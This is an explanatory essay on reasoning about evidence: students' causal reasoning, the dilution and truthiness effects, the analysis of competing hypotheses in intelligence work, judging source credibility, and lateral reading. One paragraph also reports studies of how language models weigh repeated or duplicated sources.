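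A week later the students worked through an example about algebra. A study had reported that 84% of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken a second algebra course at high school, and 20 American states then made the course a graduation requirement. About two-thirds of the students found the study convincing. They then answered worksheet questions about how pupils who take more algebra might differ from those who don't, and whether being clever, rich or already bound for college could explain both the algebra and the job.

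The students improved afterwards, but not by much on every measure:

| | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound criticisms of the causal claim (0 to 4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Kinds of causal explanation they drew (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| How well the study supports its claim (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |

The last row may show less confusion than it seems to. One student gave a study 4 out of 5 for support and then wrote that a correlation "can't determine cause". Seifert and colleagues suggest that such students were rating whether the findings were *consistent* with the claim. There is a good case for this. If music helps people to study, we would expect the survey's result, so by the probability definition the result is some evidence that music helps. The result would be equally likely if well-prepared students were the ones relaxed enough to put music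 on. The survey therefore supports both explanations over the claim that music and scores are unconnected, but it doesn't support either explanation over the other.

Seifert and colleagues conclude that the error differs from the one Kuhn described. These students could tell the theory from the evidence and see that the two matched, but many did not ask whether other theories matched the evidence just as well. This error may be easier to correct through teaching, since students can practise thinking of rival theories.

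The students' progress is open to the same kind of doubt. Everyone received the worksheet, so there was no comparison group, and the students were also taking a methods course at the time. The tests included no good experiments, so they cannot rule out that the students simply became more critical of all studies. Only 40% of the class attended all three sessions.

### Pupils who argue with each other

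If people tell stories because nobody has challenged them, arguing with others might help, but short arguments don't seem to do much. Kuhn describes a study in which Flaton interviewed real jurors waiting for assignment to a trial. They gave a verdict on a case, then discussed it with others. After the discussion, 38% changed their verdict, but their reasons were no better than before. Another study, of college students serving as mock jurors, found a slight improvement.

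Kuhn and her colleagues have since had pupils argue for months. In their method, Argue With Me, pupils prepare their case in small groups, debate in pairs against pairs from the other side, often by typing, and then write their own essays. Iordanou and Rapanta's *Argue With Me* (2021) reviews 29 studies of the method and summarises its view of evidence: "Information becomes evidence when employed in relation to a claim." It lists four ways pupils can use evidence: to support or weaken their own position, and to support or weaken the other side's.

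An essay by an 11-year-old Portuguese girl shows how the researchers mark such uses. She argued that plastic should be banned because it kills animals, and described a documentary in which penguins swallowed straws, felt full and stopped eating. The researchers counted this as evidence. They did not count her later statement that animals are food for other animals, because she never said that the deaths of some animals would therefore lead to the deaths of others.

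In *Dialog as a bridge to argumentive writing*, Shi, Matos and Kuhn (2019) followed pairs of sixth graders who debated a series of topics electronically for a whole school year. In their final essays, they connected evidence with claims better than pupils who had not taken part, especially when using it to weaken claims as well as to support them. They also understood somewhat better what evidence is for. The researchers ruled out the possibility that they had just remembered more of the information available to them. But the comparison can't separate the effect of arguing from that of a year's extra reading and writing about the topics.

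Hemberger, Kuhn and colleagues (2017), in *A Dialogic Path to Evidence-Based Argumentive Writing*, came closer to isolating the effect of one part of the teaching. All the pupils, who were low-performing middle schoolers, argued with their peers for a year. Some also received prompts with examples of how evidence can support or weaken a claim, while others received limited prompts or none. The group with the full prompts increased its use of evidence in essays faster, and by the end of the year more than half of its claims came with evidence. The pupils also did better than earlier groups who took a course without debates, though that comparison is weaker because those groups were not part of the same study.

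This result is encouraging because the prompts taught pupils how to use evidence rather than just giving them more facts, but the skill developed slowly. The pupils first used evidence to support their own side and then, increasingly, to weaken the other. They learned to use evidence that went against their own position later and less successfully. They used evidence most readily while debating, less readily in essays on the same topic, and least readily in essays on a topic they had not studied.

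## How people use information that does not bear on the claim

In some experiments, psychologists test how people use information that can't help them decide between claims. They call an item *diagnostic* if its likelihood ratio for the claims in question differs from 1. A banknote's number, for example, is not diagnostic for whether it will rain tomorrow. People often change their minds in response to nondiagnostic items, although critics dispute how many of these changes are mistakes.

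### One more figure about the same disease

Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash, and the cause must be either disease A or disease B, which are equally likely. The doctor knows that 65% of people with A have a fever. She has time to look up one more figure: how common fever is among people with B, how common a rash is among people with A, or how common a rash is among people with B.

According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), people in tasks like this typically ask for more information about the claim they already have in mind. The doctor would ask how common a rash is with A. Michael Doherty and colleagues described this tendency in 1979 and called it *pseudodiagnosticity*. In a passage quoted in *From is to ought, and back*, they said that people chose irrelevant information and ignored relevant information that was just as easy to get.

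Suppose the doctor learns that 70% of people with A have a rash. Both symptoms are common with A, so A looks like a good diagnosis. But its probability depends on two figures for B that she doesn't have. If the symptoms are independent among people with the same disease, these are some of the possibilities:

| Fever with B | Rash with B | Probability that the patient has A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 35% |
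| 65% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 96% |

If she had asked how common a fever is with B, she would have had both numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. An answer of 13% would have favoured A by a factor of 5 and raised its probability to 83%, while an answer of 91% would have lowered it to 42%. In 1982 Kern and Doherty suggested that medical schools demonstrate the effect in class to make students better at telling one disease from another.

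The psychologist Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues later argued that Doherty's group had misapplied the Bayesian standard. A simple calculation shows how they could be right. Suppose the doctor thinks that any figure she hasn't seen is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so her best guess is 50%. Before she looks anything up, the probability of A is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.5), or about 57%. If she then learned that only 10% of people with A have a rash, the probability would fall to about 21%, so the supposedly irrelevant figure could change her diagnosis. Averaged over all the answers she might get, she would pick the right disease about 65% of the time if she asked about rashes with A, and about 62% of the time if she asked about fever with B.

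On these assumptions, the usual choice is slightly better than the one Doherty and colleagues recommended. The habit is still risky, because a doctor who looks up only the symptoms of A has to keep guessing about B, however many symptoms she checks. The usual choice may therefore be a reasonable first question, which becomes a mistake only if people forget that they have not asked about B.

### Strong evidence with weak company

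People also receive undiagnostic information that they didn't ask for. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported that it weakens the effect of diagnostic information, and called this the *dilution effect*. According to Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, people in the study predicted somebody's behaviour from a group the person belonged to, and relied on the group less when they also had details that predicted nothing. For example, someone who expects a librarian to spend the weekend reading might become less sure on hearing that she has brown hair and drives a Ford.

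Psychologists have since found the effect in many studies of judgment, including some on legal cases. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* gives a common explanation, which is that people average the strength of the items when they should add it. The muddy boots had a weight of 2.6 bits in favour of a walk in the garden, and a banknote's number has a weight of 0. Their sum is 2.6 bits, which makes the probability of a walk 67%. Someone who averaged them would get 1.3 bits and a probability of 45%.

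Other psychologists reply that people are following a sensible rule of conversation, that speakers should say only what is relevant. If a friend mentions the boots and then a banknote, a listener will suppose that the banknote is relevant too. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this explains part of the effect. Participants read positive or negative information about a product, which affected their opinion of it less when undiagnostic details were included.

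This reply is persuasive for a file that a colleague has put together, since she presumably left out whatever she thought useless. It is less persuasive as a full explanation, because a listener who assumes that a detail is relevant still has to decide which way it points. A detail that might count for or against the claim gives no reason to become less sure every time. (A defender could say that people who make a strong point and then add something are often about to qualify it.)

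Peters and Rothbart found in two experiments that the direction of the effect depends on the details. In their view, people judge how well a person fits the group, and Nisbett's details happened to make the fit worse. More typical details could remove the effect or reverse it, so that a librarian who wears glasses and owns a cat might seem *more* likely to spend the weekend reading. If such details indicate what sort of librarian she is, they are at least somewhat diagnostic.

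People may also judge the combination correctly and the strong item wrongly. Most experiments show only that people give a less extreme answer when they see both items, not which answer is mistaken. To address this, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, used simple visual stimuli and asked people to judge likelihood ratios, which have correct values. As their title indicates, they doubt that the undiagnostic item dilutes the strong one.

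Conversation can hardly explain every effect of useless information. In the visual experiments of *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, people had to tell grid patterns apart while researchers varied how much of the information was undiagnostic. Small amounts made almost no difference, but larger amounts made people steadily worse at the task. This may be a different failure from dilution, since people may have had trouble seeing the useful part of the grid rather than weighing what they saw.

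### Dead or alive with a photograph

In dilution, useless information makes people less sure of a claim, but a photograph that doesn't bear on the claim can make them more sure of it. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) takes the word "truthiness" from the American comedian Stephen Colbert, who uses it for things that people feel to be true without looking them up.

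Researchers showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them obscure. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". They had three seconds to decide on each name. Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. One showed John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, at a podium with microphones and a flag.

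For obscure celebrities, a photograph made students more inclined to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. The same photograph cannot be evidence for both claims, since each denies the other. This makes the experiment unusually convincing, because nobody can defend the students by saying that the photographs were weak evidence for their answers.

Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 students in Canada and got a similar result. With another 54 students, a few words worked about as well as a picture, so the effect doesn't depend on people's trust in photographs. For Key, the words would have been "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". In a last experiment, 70 students judged general knowledge claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A photograph of the subject, in this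 case macadamia nuts, made claims seem truer, mainly when the claims were difficult. Across the four experiments, the added picture or words accounted for 5% to 19% of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained.

Newman and colleagues suspect that a picture helps people produce pseudoevidence, Kuhn's term for explanations that people offer in place of evidence. A student who sees the flag and the microphones can imagine Key's career, and may then mistake the ease of imagining it for a sign that the claim is true. Newman and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms, such as students interpreting details in the picture to suit the claim.

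The effect seems to be real but limited. It lasted up to two days in a study described in The Jury Expert's *The truthiness of visual evidence* (2013), which matters to lawyers who illustrate their arguments. Newman, Garry and colleagues replicated it several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), but found it depends on the circumstances in which people judge the claims. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information had its usual effect on people, but photographs did not make them answer "true" more often.

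A related 2008 study reported that readers thought better of the reasoning in a neuroscience article if it came with a picture of a brain, but a large replication found little or no such effect, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a statement more believable because they have met it before, has solid support, though repetition by the same source adds no evidence that the statement is true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* puts the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

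### A matrix for intelligence analysts

A method that makes people compare rival claims against each item of information should help if they ask too little about those claims and give weight to items that don't distinguish between them. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, designed one called the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. The American and British governments recommend it in handbooks for analysts. Such techniques became a standard part of analysts' training after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures.

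An analyst using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) lists every plausible claim across the top of a table and every item of information down the side. For each item, she asks how consistent it is with each claim, and she removes the items that fit all the claims equally well. Then, for each claim, she counts only the items that are inconsistent with it. The claim with the least against it is the most likely. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely each claim is, and notes what future events would show that she was wrong.

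An analyst who works along the rows compares how well one item fits several claims, which is close to applying the law of likelihood. Adding up the points against each claim, down the columns, is harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items scored from −2, highly inconsistent, to 2, highly consistent. Claim A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and claim B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours B because B has one point against it and A has two.

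Likelihoods can give the opposite answer. Suppose that the five possible scores, from lowest to highest, stand for likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that the items are independent. The items then have a combined probability of about 0.066 if A is true and 0.026 if B is true, so they favour A by a factor of 2.5. Heuer wanted analysts to try to refute claims, as Popper urged scientists to do. But Mandel and colleagues point out that one non-white swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, whereas hardly any single report could refute the claim that a country is developing a nuclear weapon.

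### What happened when researchers tested it

Cheikes and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments, using the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa as the case. Over four rounds, 24 employees of a research company read 60 items bearing on three possible causes. Participants gave more weight to items that supported what they already believed, a form of *confirmation bias*. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias, but only in people who had never worked as analysts. Each comparison was between groups of about six people, because the 12 experienced and 12 inexperienced participants were split between two methods.

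Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 features were in each, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. The man most probably belonged to the Conda tribe, at 46%, followed by the Dengo, at 31%. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) then examined the notes the same analysts had made while working.

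| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of each feature's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

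Analysts trained in ACH learned to recognise which features separated the tribes, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate. The differences in error and in the totals favoured the untrained group but were small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that ACH has no step for considering how probable each claim was to begin with. On the 12 features alone, the man fits the Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda. But only 5% of the population is Acanda, while 30% is Conda, so he is far more likely to be a Conda. Most of the analysts who used ACH ignored the tribes' sizes.

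Only 5 of the 25 analysts followed the method by counting just the inconsistent items, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent ones. Given the problem with Heuer's rule, this may have been wise, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it rather than as Heuer wrote it. The task was also artificial, with exact percentages and a truth serum to guarantee that the man answered truthfully.

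*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vague and came from a background check and two informants of varying reliability. Using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not make people's reasoning more consistent on any measure. People who used it were, if anything, a little less consistent when the same case was repeated with the labels switched.

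In the same study, participants using ACH also counted undiagnostic statements as evidence, a mistake ACH is supposed to prevent. When they thought an informant was no more likely to be right than wrong, the informant's statement should have counted equally for both claims. Instead, they scored it in favour of whatever the informant had said, giving it about a third of the influence of a completely reliable report. The control group didn't fill in these scores, so the study can't show whether ACH caused the error or merely failed to prevent it.

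Tests outside intelligence work have been no more encouraging. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either ACH or some general facts about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect and ended up equally sure of his guilt. Only about a third of the students taught ACH reported using its table.

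Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant acted as an expert for the defence, for the child's lawyer, or for the court. Experts for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than experts for the child's lawyer did. Using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly change which evidence participants emphasised or how credible they found the statement. But German experts must already consider alternative explanations, so the comparison group also had a method. The sample was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect, so ACH could still have a small benefit.

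The layout of the ACH table may be part of the reason people count only supporting items. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same information in different layouts. When the claims ran across the top, as in ACH, 62% chose the claim favoured by counting only supporting items. This fell to 39% when the claims ran down the side, perhaps because people could then read everything about one claim in a single line. In a second study of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, only 19% relied on supporting items alone and two-thirds balanced supporting and opposing items, so most analysts may not have the bias that ACH is meant to correct.

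These results aren't fully independent, since Mandel, Dhami and Karvetski worked on several of the studies and two of the papers describe the same 50 analysts. But other researchers ran the German and law school studies and also found no benefit.

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. If an analyst gave the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. Corrections of this kind reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so most of the improvement from averaging came from cancelling out extreme answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not.

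## Whether a source can be judged apart from the claim

The same source could provide strong evidence on one matter and almost none on another, because the likelihood ratio for a source's statement, as for any other item of information, always depends on the claim being assessed. Yet when people call a newspaper or a colleague reliable, they assume that they can judge a source without knowing what it has just reported. Many intelligence services make the same assumption when they mark each report with a letter from A to F for the source's past record and a number from 1 to 6 for the particular piece of information.

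### One firm, two statements

Suppose a firm makes electric heaters. The probability that it will say "our product is safe" is 0.98 if the heater is safe and 0.90 if it isn't, since hardly any firm advertises its product as dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. A buyer who thought the heater had a 50% chance of being safe should now raise that to 52%.

Now suppose the firm announces that the thermostat has a defect. The probability of such an admission is 0.30 if the defect exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, because firms often keep quiet about defects but have little reason to invent them. The ratio is 30. If the buyer had thought there was a 5% chance of this defect, she should now put it at 61%. (The firm can make both statements, one in an advertisement and the other in a recall notice a year later.)

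No single grade for the firm would cover both statements, and its record of being right wouldn't help much. If 95% of the firm's heaters are safe, it could call every heater safe and be right about 95% of the time. But a buyer who already knew that 95% were safe would learn almost nothing from those claims. To find out how informative the firm's safety claims are, she would have to look at what it said about the heaters that turned out to be dangerous.

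The firm's silence can be informative too. If it doesn't say that a heater is safe, this favours the claim that the heater is dangerous by a factor of 5 (0.10 / 0.02). If it doesn't admit to a defect, this favours the claim that there is none by a factor of only 1.4 (0.99 / 0.70).

American courts make some allowance for this difference. They generally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court, but they make an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

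*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes testimony from verification, where people can check a statement for themselves and the source adds nothing. If the heater firm publishes a calculation that anyone can repeat, its motives have no bearing on whether the arithmetic is right. With testimony, it is reasonable to ask whether the speaker has relevant expertise, has a reason to deceive, or is taking a position people wouldn't expect. The answers can change with the subject, even for the same speaker.

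### From a report to an event to a claim

The firm's statements were about the very claims the buyer wanted to assess. More often, a source reports an event and someone else argues from the event to a claim. Schum's *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (1999) gives a formula that covers both steps.

Suppose the claim H is that a certain man burgled a warehouse, and the event E is that his van stood behind it that night. The probability of E is 0.8 if he is the burglar and 0.1 if he isn't, so the van's presence would favour his guilt by a factor of 8. But the police have only a neighbour's report, E*, that she saw the van there. She reports the van with probability 0.9 if it is there (her *hit rate*) and mistakes another van for it with probability 0.2 if it isn't (her *false alarm rate*).

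Imagine 100 nights on which the man is the burglar. The van is there on 80 of them, and the neighbour reports it on 72. On the other 20 nights she reports it 4 times by mistake, which makes 76 reports. On 100 nights when he is innocent, she correctly reports the van on 9 of the 10 nights it is there and wrongly on 18 of the other 90, which makes 27 reports. The ratio is 76 / 27, or about 2.8. With h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the formula is:

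P(E* | H) / P(E* | not H) = [P(E | H)(h − f) + f] / [P(E | not H)(h − f) + f]

Juchli (2013) explains in *The evidential foundations of probabilistic reasoning* that each further step in a chain of reasoning generally weakens the evidence, an effect known as *inferential drag*. Here it reduces the ratio from 8 to 2.8. Given the neighbour's error rates, her report could favour the man's guilt by at most h / f, or 4.5, even if the van's presence proved him guilty and its absence proved him innocent.

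Schum studied such formulas by varying the numbers, and found that very small changes sometimes had drastic effects. Some variations on the neighbour show how uneven the effects can be:

| | Report's probability if he is guilty | Report's probability if he is innocent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.76 | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| She never misses the van | 0.84 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| Her false alarm rate is 0.02 | 0.724 | 0.108 | 6.7 |
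| The event is 100 times rarer under both claims | 0.206 | 0.201 | 1.02 |

False alarms matter much more here than misses. In the last row, the neighbour has her original error rates and the event would still favour guilt by a factor of 8. Her report is almost worthless as evidence, though, because nearly all such reports would be mistakes. People are seldom equally prone to mistakes about everything. A neighbour who often confuses one white van with another will hardly ever imagine a van with smashed headlights. Her false alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of report as well as on her.

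The formula also gives some support for judging sources separately. Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025), in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, separate the credibility of a report from the relevance of the event it describes. To test how well the neighbour recognises vans in the dark, an optician would need to know what the neighbour reported, but not about the burglary or what the police want to prove with the report.

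This separation fails if the truth of the claim affects the report directly. A guilty suspect might pay the neighbour to keep quiet. Suppose she would then report the van on 20 of the 100 nights when he is guilty and 27 of the 100 nights when he is innocent. Her report would slightly favour his innocence. To judge her as a witness, the police would have to consider the claim they were investigating.

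### What carries over from one report to the next

Some features of a source apply to more claims than others. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) divides a source's credibility into competence, veracity and accuracy. Veracity depends partly on the source's character and past record, and partly on whether other evidence confirms or contradicts the report in question. In its example, someone who knows only that a source is truthful has a very weak basis for believing the report. For instance, an honest neighbour with poor eyesight can still be wrong about the van.

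A source's character probably carries over best from one subject to another, though even an honest person may lie to protect a son. Competence carries over less well, since a good cardiologist may know nothing about vans. The accuracy of a source's account can also depend on where the source was standing.

In the trial of Nicola Sacco, for example, one witness was Peiser, who worked on the second floor of a shoe factory overlooking the scene of the robbery. He testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw a man he identified as Sacco. A colleague, Constantino, testified that several workers, including Peiser, dived under a workbench when the shots were fired.

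Peiser's location has no direct bearing on whether Sacco killed the guard. Schum calls testimony like Constantino's *ancillary evidence*, which is evidence about the strength of other evidence. If Constantino was right, Peiser could not have seen the gunman at that moment, but he could still have heard the shots. Constantino's testimony is therefore a reason to doubt Peiser about who was in the street, but hardly a reason to doubt him about whether anyone fired.

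Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane sorted 395 items of evidence about the case, from the trial and later writings, and classified 231 as ancillary. They had no statistics on how often Peiser was right. Schum argues that without such statistics, people have to estimate a witness's hit rate and false alarm rate from ancillary evidence. Most of this evidence concerns what the witness was in a position to know on one occasion, which a general grade leaves out.

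### A forged decree and a flu trial

A document's value as evidence can also depend on the question. For centuries popes and their supporters appealed to the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century emperor Constantine appears to give the pope authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery, partly because of its language, which included "satraps", a title that Roman officials of Constantine's time did not use. Historians now generally date it to the eighth century.

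The forged decree is worthless as evidence of what Constantine gave the pope. Forgers could have written it whether or not he had made such a gift, and people who had a genuine deed would have had less need to forge one. But the decree is good evidence about the forgers, because it shows what powers they wanted the pope to have and whose authority they thought would impress people. The word "satraps" is a reason to distrust the decree as a source on the fourth century, and it also helps historians work out when and where the forgers wrote it.

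Someone who believes in judging sources separately can fairly reply that a historian of the eighth century doesn't believe what the decree says about Constantine either. She uses it as evidence about the people who made it, much as Collingwood's constable used a false confession. What the decree says is unreliable whichever question she asks, so the example shows that a document's value as evidence depends on the claim, but not that its credibility does. The heater firm is a better example of credibility depending on the claim, because the buyer relies on what the firm says both times. Still, an archivist who threw away every unreliable document would destroy much of the evidence about forgers.

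Many organisations that write medical treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, but reviewers can lower the rating for several reasons, including *indirectness*, which means that the patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the trials differ from those the question is about.

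GRADE's guidance gives the example of antiviral drugs for influenza. Good randomised trials had shown that the drugs worked against seasonal flu, so for that question the evidence was direct. A panel then had to advise on avian flu, for which there were no such trials. The panel thought the avian virus might respond much less well to the drugs, so it lowered the rating by two levels for indirectness, from high to low, although nobody had found a new fault in the trials.

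This resembles Cartwright's school breakfasts, which may help pupils in one city and not in another, but GRADE turns an all-or-nothing condition into a matter of degree. It also has a separate category for faults in how researchers ran a trial, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting. Reviewers apply this category to each outcome separately, even though it seems to concern only the trial. They have good reason to, because the same trial can be a good source on deaths and a poor one on pain. Knowing the treatment may affect how much pain patients report but can hardly affect whether a doctor records them as dead.

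### Two reports with one origin

People often trust a report more if a second source confirms it, and how much more depends on whether the two sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if each one's report depends only on the fact it is about, not on other facts or on what the other sources say.

Suppose a second neighbour, with the same error rates, also reports the van. It is tempting to multiply 2.8 by 2.8 and conclude that the two reports favour the man's guilt by a factor of 7.9. That would be too much, even if the neighbours have never spoken to each other. The calculation has to go through the van:

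- If he is guilty, the probability of both reports is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656.
- If he is innocent, it is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.117.

The ratio is about 5.6. A third neighbour would raise it to 7.3, but no number of neighbours could raise it above 8, because they can at most prove that the van was there. Their reports are independent once we know whether the van was there, but not once we know only whether the man is guilty.

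Juchli and colleagues call such reports *corroborative*, because they refer to the same event. Reports of different events that support the same claim are *converging*. A shopkeeper with the same error rates might report that the man bought a crowbar, an event that also has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1. The combined ratio would then be the product of the two ratios, 7.9, provided that the van and the crowbar were independent given his guilt or innocence. Reports of further events could raise it well above 8.

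The Sacco trial has a more extreme case of overlap. Another witness, Wade, stood about 150 feet from the robbery and would say only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. If Peiser was right that Sacco was there, a man who looked like Sacco was there, and Wade's testimony adds nothing. It has value only to the extent that Peiser might be wrong.

Whether two reports are independent can also depend on the claim. Suppose two newspapers covering a flood take the river's height from the same gauge, but each sends its own reporter to count the damaged houses. Their articles provide only one measurement to support the claim that the river rose four metres, and a faulty gauge would mislead both papers. But they provide two separate counts to support the claim that the flood damaged 200 houses.

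Juchli discusses a similar case, asking whether DNA evidence is twice as strong when two laboratories analyse the same trace. A second matching result strengthens the claim that the trace has a certain DNA profile, because the laboratories are unlikely to make the same mistake. It adds much less support to the claim that the suspect attacked somebody, because both laboratories would find the DNA even if it had got there innocently, as it may have in the example of the tights.

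Copying is the simplest kind of shared origin. If 30 websites reprint the heater firm's statement that its product is safe, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.09, because the copies depend on the statement and not on the heater. A reader who took them for 30 independent reports would raise 1.09 to the 30th power and get a ratio of about 13.

The same problem arises when language models answer questions from web pages. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small, openly available models 160 words of text supporting one answer to a question. When the words came from one origin, presenting them as four records instead of one raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four origins, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Part of these effects may have come from the extra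 headings and labels, because they shrank to 1 to 13 points in a control that kept the headings and labels constant. Splitting up texts from one invented advertising campaign increased their influence on three models but reduced it on the fourth. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records by origin, claim by claim, before a model receives them, but they prove that no program can always do this from the text alone, since identical text can have different origins. According to them, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition could reverse models' preferences for more credible sources. Models may also trust a source only on certain subjects. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant with an accurate forecasting record had less influence on models' answers about natural causes if he credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, and gained almost no influence on spiritual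 matters.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading comes close to judging a source apart from what it says. A lateral reader who lands on an unfamiliar website soon leaves it to search for what others say about the people behind it. Checklists such as the CRAAP test take a different approach. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* explains that the CRAAP test has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

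The term "lateral reading" comes from Wineburg and McGrew (2017), who watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes a leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as likely victims of bullying, although studies show that gay pupils are bullied more than others.

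In another task, participants assessed an article from minimumwage.com that argued higher wages in the United States would raise food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The site describes itself as a project of a non-profit research institute. A public relations company that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
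|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for assessing the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score on the wage site, before a prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations company | 100% | 60% | 40% |

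All the fact-checkers rated the Academy as the more reliable organisation, while half the historians wavered and 60% of the students chose the College. Seven historians commented on the references at the foot of the College's article, and several took them as a sign of trustworthiness. Students praised the article's layout, bullet points and lack of advertisements. These features are poor evidence of reliability, since an organisation can add references and bullet points whether or not its advice is sound.

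One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before looking the organisation up. When he came back, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. He still read the article, but he used his judgment of the source to interpret it.

The study is good evidence that fact-checkers are quicker at finding out who runs a website, but weaker evidence that they are better at finding out whether a claim is true, because participants earned their scores mostly by identifying the organisation. A lobbying company for restaurants would presumably publish arguments against higher wages whether or not they were correct. Like the heater firm's advertisement, its article should therefore change a reader's mind very little, but that doesn't make the article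 false. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites whose appearance concealed who ran them, where looking up the organisation would help most.

The fact-checkers' advantage may depend on the task. *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew's later study of a disputed historical claim, identified successful approaches that both fact-checkers and historians used to find reliable information efficiently.

### Teaching people to check sources

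Lateral reading can be taught, though the benefits vary a lot. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. On average, the teaching improved results by 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55, but its advantage over the other methods was statistically uncertain. Results differed so much between studies that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

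Fendt and colleagues also compared lessons about sources alone with lessons that covered the content of texts as well. Source-only lessons had an average effect of 0.48 and combined lessons 0.37, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people do better by ignoring what a source says.

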